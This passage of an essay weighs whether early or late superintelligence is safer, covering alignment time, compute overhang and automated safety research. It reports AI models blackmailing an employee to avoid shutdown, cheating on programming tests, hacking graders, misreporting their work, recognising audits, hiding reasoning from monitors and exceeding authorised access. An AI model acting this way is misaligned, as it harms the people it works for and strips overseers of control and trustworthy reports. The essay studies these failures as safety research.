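So Yudkowsky and Soares hold a version of the middle case in which alignment takes a very long time. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it needs between 30 and 100 years of work, with every length equally likely. The risk is then 100% if superintelligence arrives in either three or 15 years, and 57% if it arrives in 60. Someone who believes this won't care whether it arrives in 2029 or 2041, but will still want a halt that lasts for generations. Soares's complaint adds the condition that years count towards the total only if people spend them on the right problems.

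In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. He says it is fundamentally wrong to see building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts this instead of arguing for it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei made the more specific claim that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

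That is a strong claim about how much work is left. In the example with a 40% middle case spread over 20 years, two extra years lower the risk only from 64% to 60%. If the middle case were spread over five years, two extra years would lower the risk from 46% to 30%. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't believe that developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. Amodei and Lifland both think that time can make the difference between success and failure, but they disagree about how much is needed.

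Amodei also thinks that extra time would have been close to worthless in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that matters. Slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic likewise wrote in a 2023 document that many of the worst problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, and that researchers might make little progress on them sooner. If that is right, some alignment work could not be done in advance, and some of the years before such systems exist should not count towards T.

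### Whether early AI would be easier to align

All these calculations assume that W is the same whenever AI arrives, which requires people to build the same kind of AI in each case. A superintelligence built in 2050 might use methods that nobody has invented yet, and it could be much easier or much harder to align than one developed from today's large language models.

Forethought's point that models learn about human values from text favours early arrival. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) why learning from text might make a system fairly nice to people as well as knowledgeable about them. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and it then writes what it predicts. It therefore picks up human habits, including a good deal of ordinary decency, along with human skills. People don't learn this way. Someone with no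 social instincts who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream but doesn't come to want to queue politely.

Byrnes uses made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much pretraining contributes to a model's abilities. The chance of a correct answer is 1 in 10^50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all the later stages. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10^47, and the later stages multiply it by 300. On this view, the later stages mostly select among behaviours that the model has already copied from people.

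Hubinger expects trouble from other parts of training but agrees that pretraining looks safe. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5 to 10% chance that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1 to 5%, because much larger models had continued to behave as predictors of text and not as agents with their own aims.

This advantage may wear off before superintelligence arrives, which would weaken the argument for early arrival. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the model tries many approaches and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Byrnes thinks this gradually undoes the benefit of pretraining. Human feedback can't distinguish a model that is nice from one that is nice only until it has an opportunity to betray people, because both get the same ratings. Training for success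 by any means then favours the ruthless model. If language models reach superintelligence, Byrnes expects them to need far more of this training and to be shaped far less by human text.

Hubinger is most worried about the same thing. In 2024 he gave a 20 to 25% chance that reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, would produce catastrophically misaligned agents. Such tasks reward gathering resources and power. By late 2025 he thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training, so the good record of earlier models was weak evidence of what it would produce.

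The evidence since then is mixed. Leike reports that early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied often enough to make him nervous. Anthropic then had one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judged the result, and by this measure its models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. One kind of misconduct, which included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, fell to essentially zero after simple changes to training. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand the models' work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, agrees that more capable models have been better aligned, but says the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

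By September 2026, Amodei had described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He also reports similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. These systems had all learned from human text, but whatever decency they took from it did not prevent the kind of behaviour that Byrnes and Hubinger expected from heavy reinforcement learning. One severe incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

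### Byrnes's case that a worse design is coming

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI, not from language models. Nobody has yet invented this kind of AI, which would learn by the same basic methods as the human brain. Human brains invented language and science without any earlier text to copy, so some such method must exist. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks it might take two years at most to go from first looking impressive to being superintelligent, and that it would run on very little computing power.

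A system like this would skip the stage in which language models absorb human habits. All its aims would come from a reward function, which is code that scores what happens to the system. People have often written such code badly. In one well-known case, a program learned to pause a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI with an ordinary reward function would regard people as another mechanism to exploit, and would be kind only when that served its aims.

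If Byrnes is right, the safety of today's designs doesn't show that superintelligence will be safe, and the kind of AI that would arrive later is more dangerous. He nevertheless wants AGI to come later. He thinks alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready, and with such a short takeoff they would have to do nearly all the work beforehand. He is also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Most people find it rewarding in itself to be kind and to fit in, so a reward function with that effect is possible. Nobody knows how to write one, but researchers can already study human brains, which contain one.

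The most obvious reply is that language models may reach superintelligence first. In 2025 Byrnes predicted that they would remain useful research tools, like programming software, and would not become autonomous researchers. Amodei's account of 2026 counts against that prediction. He says AI progress has been drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The design could still change, since AIs that do research might invent the brain-like kind. Byrnes was still defending his view in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira.

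Belrose also thinks most of the case for easy control would apply to systems other than language models, as long as developers can optimise their insides directly. Byrnes doubts this, because a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain ever erasing it, so learning doesn't always remove hidden aims. A brain-like AI would also keep learning while in use, so the results of an experiment on it might not hold once it had learned more.

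Someone could accept much of Byrnes's argument and still think a later arrival would be safer. The table gives invented figures for both designs, using the same method as before.

| Design | No extra work needed | 0 to 20 years needed | More than anyone will have | Risk if AI arrives in 3 years | Risk if AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
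| Brain-like AI | 10% | 50% | 40% | 82.5% | 52.5% |

If a superintelligence that arrives in three years has a 90% chance of being a language model, the overall risk for that date is 49%. If one that arrives in 15 years is equally likely to be a language model or brain-like, its risk is 40%, because the extra work lowers the risk by more than the greater chance of a brain-like design raises it. The two dates are equally risky only if the later system has about an 87% chance of being brain-like. Byrnes would probably accept a number that high, but someone who thinks language models have a fair chance of reaching superintelligence would not.

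A deliberate delay could also change how AI is designed. If governments held back language models by restricting access to large amounts of computing power, developers would have more reason to look for methods that need less of it. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might learn to think at a human level on something like a gaming computer, which no government could easily track. A pause that stopped only large projects might then give researchers more years to work on alignment, but also steer developers towards a design that takes more years to align.

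## Time before and after AI reaches human level

The calculations so far have mostly treated every year of safety research as equally valuable. Many people think the last years before superintelligence will be far more valuable, because researchers will then have AI close to human level. If so, the total time until superintelligence matters less than how long researchers have such AI before superintelligence arrives.

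Near-human AI would give researchers better evidence of how highly capable systems behave. For example, today's models may not be capable enough to try to deceive their developers, so researchers have to guess whether a more capable system would. With a near-human system, they could create situations that reward deception and observe how it responds. They could also use the system to do safety research. A company with a model that can do a safety researcher's job can run thousands of copies of it, whereas training thousands of people would take years.

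If Amodei is right that current models already make safety researchers much more productive, this valuable period has begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that his company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Both men run companies that build such models, so they benefit if people accept this argument. The argument also applies less to the theoretical work that Soares considers the bottleneck, since nobody needs a powerful model to look for the right concepts. But AI has become good at mathematics, so it may speed up some of the theory too.

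### A burst of progress after AGI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom quantifies the idea. He divides the future at the point when AGI could first be deployed, though he doesn't define AGI precisely or distinguish it sharply from superintelligence. Before that point, researchers can develop theory and study weaker systems, but they don't know exactly how the eventual AGI will work, so Bostrom expects moderate progress.

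Once researchers have the system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months. They can examine how it fails, alter it directly while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the work. He thinks progress will stay fast for about another year, although they will have already made the easiest improvements. It will then return to roughly its earlier pace for several years. After that it will become very slow, because only fundamental research and entirely new designs will be left.

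The scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* use the rates below. Each rate is a fraction of the remaining risk, and the monthly rates are calculated from the yearly ones.

| Period | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 9.5% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
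| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | 0.2% |

If early progress is 5% a year, a month during the burst removes about 22 times as much of the remaining risk as a month before AGI. If early progress is 10% a year, it removes 11 times as much.

The risk in the model is the probability that AI causes human extinction when its developers launch it, meaning that they deploy it on a large scale. If g is the yearly rate in a period and t is the number of years spent in it,

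risk at launch = risk of launching today × (1 − g₁)^t₁ × (1 − g₂)^t₂ × …

Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk and that progress before AGI cuts this risk by 5% a year. If AGI arrives in ten years and its developers launch it immediately, the risk is 50% × 0.95^10, or 29.9%. If AGI arrives in five years but they wait through the burst and the year of fast progress, the risk is 50% × 0.95^5 × 0.30^0.3 × 0.75, or 20.2%. The risk from the early AGI is about a third lower, even though it launches nearly four years sooner.

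| | No pause | Pause of 0.3 years | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 5 years | 38.7% | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| AGI in 10 years | 29.9% | 20.9% | 15.6% |

On these assumptions, a pause of 1.3 years is worth as much as 12.7 years of work before AGI. If early progress is 10% a year, the same pause is worth only 6.2 years of that work. The risks are then nearly equal, at 15.4% for the early AGI with the long pause and 17.4% for the late AGI without one.

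The difference in this comparison comes entirely from the pause. In every column of the table, the later AGI is safer, because extra time before AGI never reduces safety in the model. Bostrom recommends hurrying towards AGI in many scenarios, but he bases that advice on the interests of people now alive, many of whom would die while waiting.

An early arrival would therefore lower the risk only if it made a pause more likely. If developers were certain not to pause after a late arrival, an early arrival would need at least a 47% chance of a 1.3-year pause to be as safe. If the chance of a pause after a late arrival were 50%, an early arrival would need at least an 86% chance. Nothing in the model suggests that an early arrival would make a pause more likely.

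Bostrom is unsure whether a pause would happen. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. A few months might cover the burst but not the year after it. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), and Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks.

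In the model, having the real system also lets developers test it. They run a test each time their work has cut the remaining risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails 30% of the time. Such tests identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. With AGI in five years and early progress of 5% a year, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Part of that improvement comes from developers waiting almost two years longer on average.

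Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate a pattern and did not derive them from data. The sharp jump at AGI is also doubtful. If Amodei is right about current models, some of the burst comes before AGI and the rate climbs gradually. In that case, losing five years of work would do little harm while models are weak but a lot of harm just before AGI.

A more serious problem is that the system researchers study during the pause may not be the one that causes a catastrophe. Bostrom's burst depends on researchers having the actual system to study. If AGI soon designs a much stronger successor that works differently, the system they studied is only a precursor, and some of what they learned may not apply. The burst is most useful when takeoff is slow enough for researchers to study each system before the next one replaces it.

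### Whether an early arrival slows takeoff

In a 2023 statement, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. They thought short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, which would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. They also expected coordination to be easier, and supporters of this view pointed out that only a few companies led the field at the time.

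The argument about takeoff depends on compute overhang, which is computing power that is available but not yet used for AI. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If everyone stopped working on AI for ten years and then discovered how to build AGI, it might run on a small cluster of computers. Anyone with a large data centre could then run an enormous number of copies, or a much bigger version, almost at once. If developers instead use new chips as they become available, each increase in computing power produces a somewhat better model, and little unused computing power is left for a sudden jump.

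A pause today might therefore add time with weak AI but reduce time with strong AI. Suppose a six-month pause leaves enough unused computing power to shorten the later period of fast safety progress by three months. At Bostrom's rates, with early progress of 5% a year, the six months remove 2.5% of the risk, but losing the three months raises it by 7.5%. Overall, the pause slightly increases the risk, even though AGI arrives later.

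The risk of a computing overhang is a good argument against some kinds of pause, but it doesn't show that short timelines are safer in general. AGI might take ten more years because people stop working on it, or because they work on it constantly and it turns out to be hard. In the first case, unused computing power accumulates. In the second, developers use it as it becomes available, so a late arrival need not come with a larger overhang than an early one.

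Critics also replied that there was already plenty of room for a jump in 2023, because investment in AI could still rise steeply. If someone had found a method for AGI that year, developers could have raised far more money and quickly given it much more computing power. That room shrinks as spending approaches the limits of what investors, chip factories and power grids can supply, so on this view an earlier arrival comes with a larger overhang. Some critics also doubted OpenAI's sincerity, because Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of computing power.

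Forethought expects an early arrival to go with a faster takeoff, partly because easy progress would shorten the time both before and after AI reaches human level. Its other argument is about how AI could speed up its own development. AI could improve the software used to build AI, design better chips, or help make more of them. Better software can be in use almost immediately, while a new chip has to be manufactured and a new factory can take years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster of these processes first.

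If better software is enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, takeoff can begin as soon as AI automates software research and end before anyone has built a new factory. If software is not enough, people have to wait for AI to automate chip design and production, so superintelligence comes later and takeoff is slower. Forethought thinks that if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, people would have little time to use human-level AI labour under their control before superintelligence arrived. If full automation came only by 2045, it thinks they might be able to use a substantial amount of this labour.

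Both of Forethought's arguments are evidential. An early arrival would be a sign that progress is easy or that software is enough, but postponing AGI would not change whether either is true. The overhang argument is causal, so it is consistent to believe both that early arrival is a bad sign and that a badly designed delay would make takeoff faster.

### What has happened since 2023

Investment rose steeply, as the critics said it could. Single companies now build data-centre campuses that draw about a gigawatt of power. This shows how much room for growth there was when Altman claimed that overhang would be larger later, though it doesn't refute his claim.

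Progress has also sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Among more recent models, they have doubled about every three and a half months, or grown about tenfold a year.

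Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the time developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and having models do more computation per question. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts at writing code and no outside tools on it.

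Some of this may have been a one-off gain. Developers had used much less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase the amount for reinforcement learning very quickly until it caught up. This was a small overhang, and it appeared while companies were working as fast as they could.

A sharper change came in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss, measured on text from the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, the loss falls as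 much in six months as it previously did in three and a half years. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

One explanation is that AI had started to speed up research. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives a more mundane one. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used the computing power that had become available in the meantime. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 the culmination of a two-year research effort, which fits this explanation.

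If gw is right, this was a compute overhang inside a company that never paused. A technical obstacle can leave computing power unused just as a regulation can. The episode supports Altman's belief that unused computing power leads to jumps, but undermines the hope that moving fast will prevent them.

The jump in loss has not produced an equally clear jump in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability stayed on trend. METR suggests the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss also misses other differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference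 came from reinforcement learning.

These limitations matter for any attempt to time a pause well. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It could also use the pause to look for better training methods, as Lorica notes. If it then used them all as soon as the limit rose, the pause would end in the kind of jump that OpenAI worried about in 2023.

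### AI that does AI research

How long people have with near-human AI depends largely on how much that AI speeds up work on its successors. The best evidence comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

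Anthropic has reported that its staff add eight times as much code to its projects each day as they did before AI. More code doesn't translate directly into more research, because researchers also have to choose what to try and wait for experiments. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic can do.

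Doubling each researcher's output might not halve the time it takes to produce new models, because experiments also need computing power. METR (2026) notes that any acceleration in capability becomes visible only in finished models. It adds that estimating AI's contribution requires subtracting the effects of human research and computing power, and that companies are more likely to report successes than failures.

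What happens after AGI depends partly on why it arrived early. If AI arrives early because companies have spent heavily on computing, takeoff might slow down when they can no longer increase spending at the same rate. If it arrives early because AI keeps finding ways to get more from each chip, the same process could continue through takeoff. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That would support Forethought's view that an early arrival and a fast takeoff go together, though gw's explanation of the OpenAI data gives both human research and computing power a large role.

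### AI that does alignment research

Faster capabilities research during takeoff doesn't have to be bad for safety if AI speeds up alignment research just as much. Suppose takeoff would last 36 months without AI's help, and AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast. Takeoff then lasts only 12 months, but researchers do as much alignment work in each month with near-human AI as in three ordinary months, so they reach superintelligence knowing as much about alignment as they would have without AI's help.

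The optimistic plan is to use each generation of AI to align the next. Its supporters argue that building an AI that helps with alignment is much easier than solving alignment directly, and that people can judge research more easily than they can produce it. The AI would need to be good only at research, so it might not have to be dangerous. If each model is a little stronger than the last, people never have to rely on a system far beyond their ability to check.

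AI already does some of this work, such as Anthropic's automated audits for misbehaviour. In a METR note from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

That result is a success for AI labour, since the agents helped to find a real problem with the tests. But the problem is bad news for the plan, because if a model can recognise an alignment test, its good behaviour on the test may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. If an AI doing research develops a new training method and reports excellent test scores, the method might have made the next model trustworthy, or it might have taught that model to recognise the tests.

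Capabilities research has an advantage here because agents can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, so they can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. Alignment research has no equally good score for whether a much more capable system will pursue the intended goals. The available measures, such as the rate of misbehaviour in an audit, are easiest to improve on problems people already know how to detect.

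Automatic checks can mislead even in ordinary programming. In March 2026, METR examined AI-written software changes that had passed a standard set of tests and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Maintainers can at least read the code and say what is wrong, but experts may disagree about whether a new safety argument for a superintelligent design is any good, as alignment researchers often do about each other's work.

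Slow checking can leave people worse off even if AI makes every safety researcher more productive. Suppose people have to do 30% of alignment research themselves, because that part consists of checking and judgment, but only 10% of capabilities research. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, alignment research becomes 2.7 times as fast and capabilities research 5.3 times as fast. By the time AI reaches any given level, researchers have done about half as much alignment work as they would have without AI's help. The percentages are invented, but the effect occurs whenever alignment research depends more on people than capabilities research does.

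This is also the best argument for placing a pause after AGI. If a company stops making its models more capable and moves its AI labour to alignment, faster capability progress doesn't offset the 2.7-fold speed-up in the example. Without a pause or another way of favouring safety research, there is much less reason to expect Bostrom's burst.

People would also have to trust the AI that does the work. A misaligned system could hide flaws in its research or leave out a result that would lead its developers to change its goals. Forethought notes that the most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, help train them and secure important computer systems against them. These defences become less effective as the gap in capability between the trusted model and the new one grows. In a fast takeoff, a model that people had spent months learning to trust could soon be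 too weak to supervise the newest system, and they would have little time to establish whether a stronger one could be trusted.

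## Finding and fixing failures between one model and the next

Engineers have made most technologies safer by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and the manufacturer changes the design. AI developers also learn this way when they see a model misbehave and train the next one differently. If they need many rounds of this before anyone can trust a superintelligence, an early arrival might not leave enough time.

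A round makes later systems safer only if five things happen:

1. A failure appears while people can still survive it.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Researchers work out what caused it.
4. They find a fix.
5. The fix still works in a more capable model.

Extra time helps most with noticing, understanding and fixing failures, because people have to do that work. It helps less if a dangerous flaw first appears in a system too powerful to stop, or if every fix fails as soon as models become more capable.

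### The pace of new models

Suppose researchers take six months to fix a failure. If their company releases a new model once a year, the fix is ready for the next one. If it releases one every two months, three newer models are out by the time the fix is ready, and all three may have the same fault. They may also have new faults that nobody has started to study.

In this example, a company that releases a model every two months will release the next one before it has fixed the last one's failures, whether superintelligence arrives in 2029 or 2049.

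Frequent releases do little harm if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a model in its Claude family, on 1 September 2026, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it matched or slightly exceeded Fable 5.1 at AI research. A fix for a failure in one model would probably have worked on the other.

How far capability rises while researchers work on a fix matters more. By METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete used to grow 1.8-fold every six months. At the more recent rate it grows 3.3-fold, so a fix has to keep working through a much larger increase in capability.

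A fast pace and an early arrival often go together, because developers have to cover the same distance from today's models to superintelligence in less time. At a steady rate, capability would rise by a sixth of that distance during a six-month fix if superintelligence were three years away, and by a thirtieth if it were 15 years away. But a late arrival could also follow 12 years of stagnation and three years of very fast progress. Researchers would then be just as rushed at the end, and the years of stagnation would mostly have helped them fix weak models.

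AI that speeds up AI research can both bring superintelligence closer and shorten the gaps between models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR has estimated that AI speeds up this research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and potentially up to threefold. As with alignment research in general, this is harmful only if AI speeds up fixing failures by less than it speeds up AI research.

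### How Anthropic stopped the blackmail

The blackmail mentioned earlier is a failure that developers found and fixed. In Anthropic's test, a model works as an agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time. No Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had done so in this test when Anthropic published an account, *Teaching Claude why*, in May 2026.

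*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical report, considers three possible causes of this behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely to blame. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using software tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

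The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure text.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
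| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice was the most useful, even though the advice looked the least like the tests. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit for misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests mostly improved results on those tests.

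The researchers had to try many versions of their training text to find this out. They produced the advice by having Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A team with time for only one attempt could easily have concluded that training on advice didn't work.

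A second approach was to train models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In tests on a small model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks, so further training doesn't always undo a fix.

Anthropic used the narrower method first. It trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and had released Sonnet 4.5 by early October (Anthropic, 2025). The blackmail rate was then near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which came out in November and was the first model to get the broader training. The narrow fix therefore took roughly five months and the broader one roughly six. Anthropic had released at least two newer models before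 the broader fix was ready.

Haste can therefore do harm even when a fix appears to work. A company in a hurry might stop after the narrow fix, since it brings the score close to zero. It would then have lost a test that revealed a wider problem, without solving that problem. Sonnet 4.5's score may also have understated its misalignment. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the model's score on one misalignment test rose from 0% to 8%.

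### Why cheating has been harder to stop

Developers have had less success stopping models from cheating on programming tasks. They measure cheating by giving a model problems that have no honest solution and counting how often it passes the checks dishonestly. Anthropic was already testing for this when it released Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, cheated on 45.0% of such problems. Mythos Preview, which followed in April, cheated on 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's system card (the report on abilities and risks that accompanies a release).

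That was the lowest rate of any Claude model up to then, but still more than a third. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rate was 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20.0% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat. In a test of how fast it could make a training program run, it moved the work to an untimed part of the program. At least six months after Anthropic began publishing measurements of this problem, its models cheated less, but it had no complete fix.

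Progress can be faster on related problems. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in one test, Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its own programming work 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5 is also larger and more capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better safety training.

Cheating may last longer than blackmail because training rewards undetected cheating. Anthropic found that cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, and traced at least some of these effects to particular training data. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage it. Developers also have to fix the tasks, and they keep adding new ones.

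The successes with blackmail should therefore not inspire too much confidence in the fifth step. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He found that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it comes from the same company as the report on blackmail and was written seven months later. It is also consistent with that report, in which some kinds of training carried over to new situations and others did not.

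Noticing failures is getting harder as well. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether the model recognises an audit as a test and whether this affects its behaviour. They found signs of this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The forum user cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the models would behave if they didn't suspect a test. The figures make a good audit result less reassuring, though they don't show that the models are hiding anything.

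Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. Researchers can try to read models' internal activity instead, but they need time to develop the methods and learn how far to trust them.

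AI could shorten the search for a fix, at least when researchers can already measure the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving it. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

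This is encouraging evidence for the fourth step and some evidence for the fifth. However, the agents began with problems that people had already noticed and built tests for, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can speed up noticing new problems. A model 4.7 times larger may also be much closer to the original than a superintelligence would be.

### Warning shots in 2026

A company can notice and fix a failure without anyone outside hearing about it. A warning shot, by contrast, could make people put more effort into safety or accept a delay, even if nobody has found a technical fix.

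Some alarming events show only that a model is capable of doing harm. In April 2026, as Data Science Dojo notes, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners. It did so because the model was skilled at hacking. That skill meant someone could use the model to do harm, or the model could do harm itself if it pursued bad goals, but it wasn't evidence that the model's goals were bad.

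Other events that summer did reveal misalignment. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests, in which the model was meant to have internet access. In all these cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking.

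Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it had at least partly completed the second step, but not the fourth or fifth. By the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, its automated assessment had rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. Either the assessment missed the problem, or a low average rate still allowed a few serious incidents.

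Anthropic's later review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world effects. They are useful warnings because they did so little harm, though such small failures are also easy to dismiss.

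### Whether a later arrival brings more warnings

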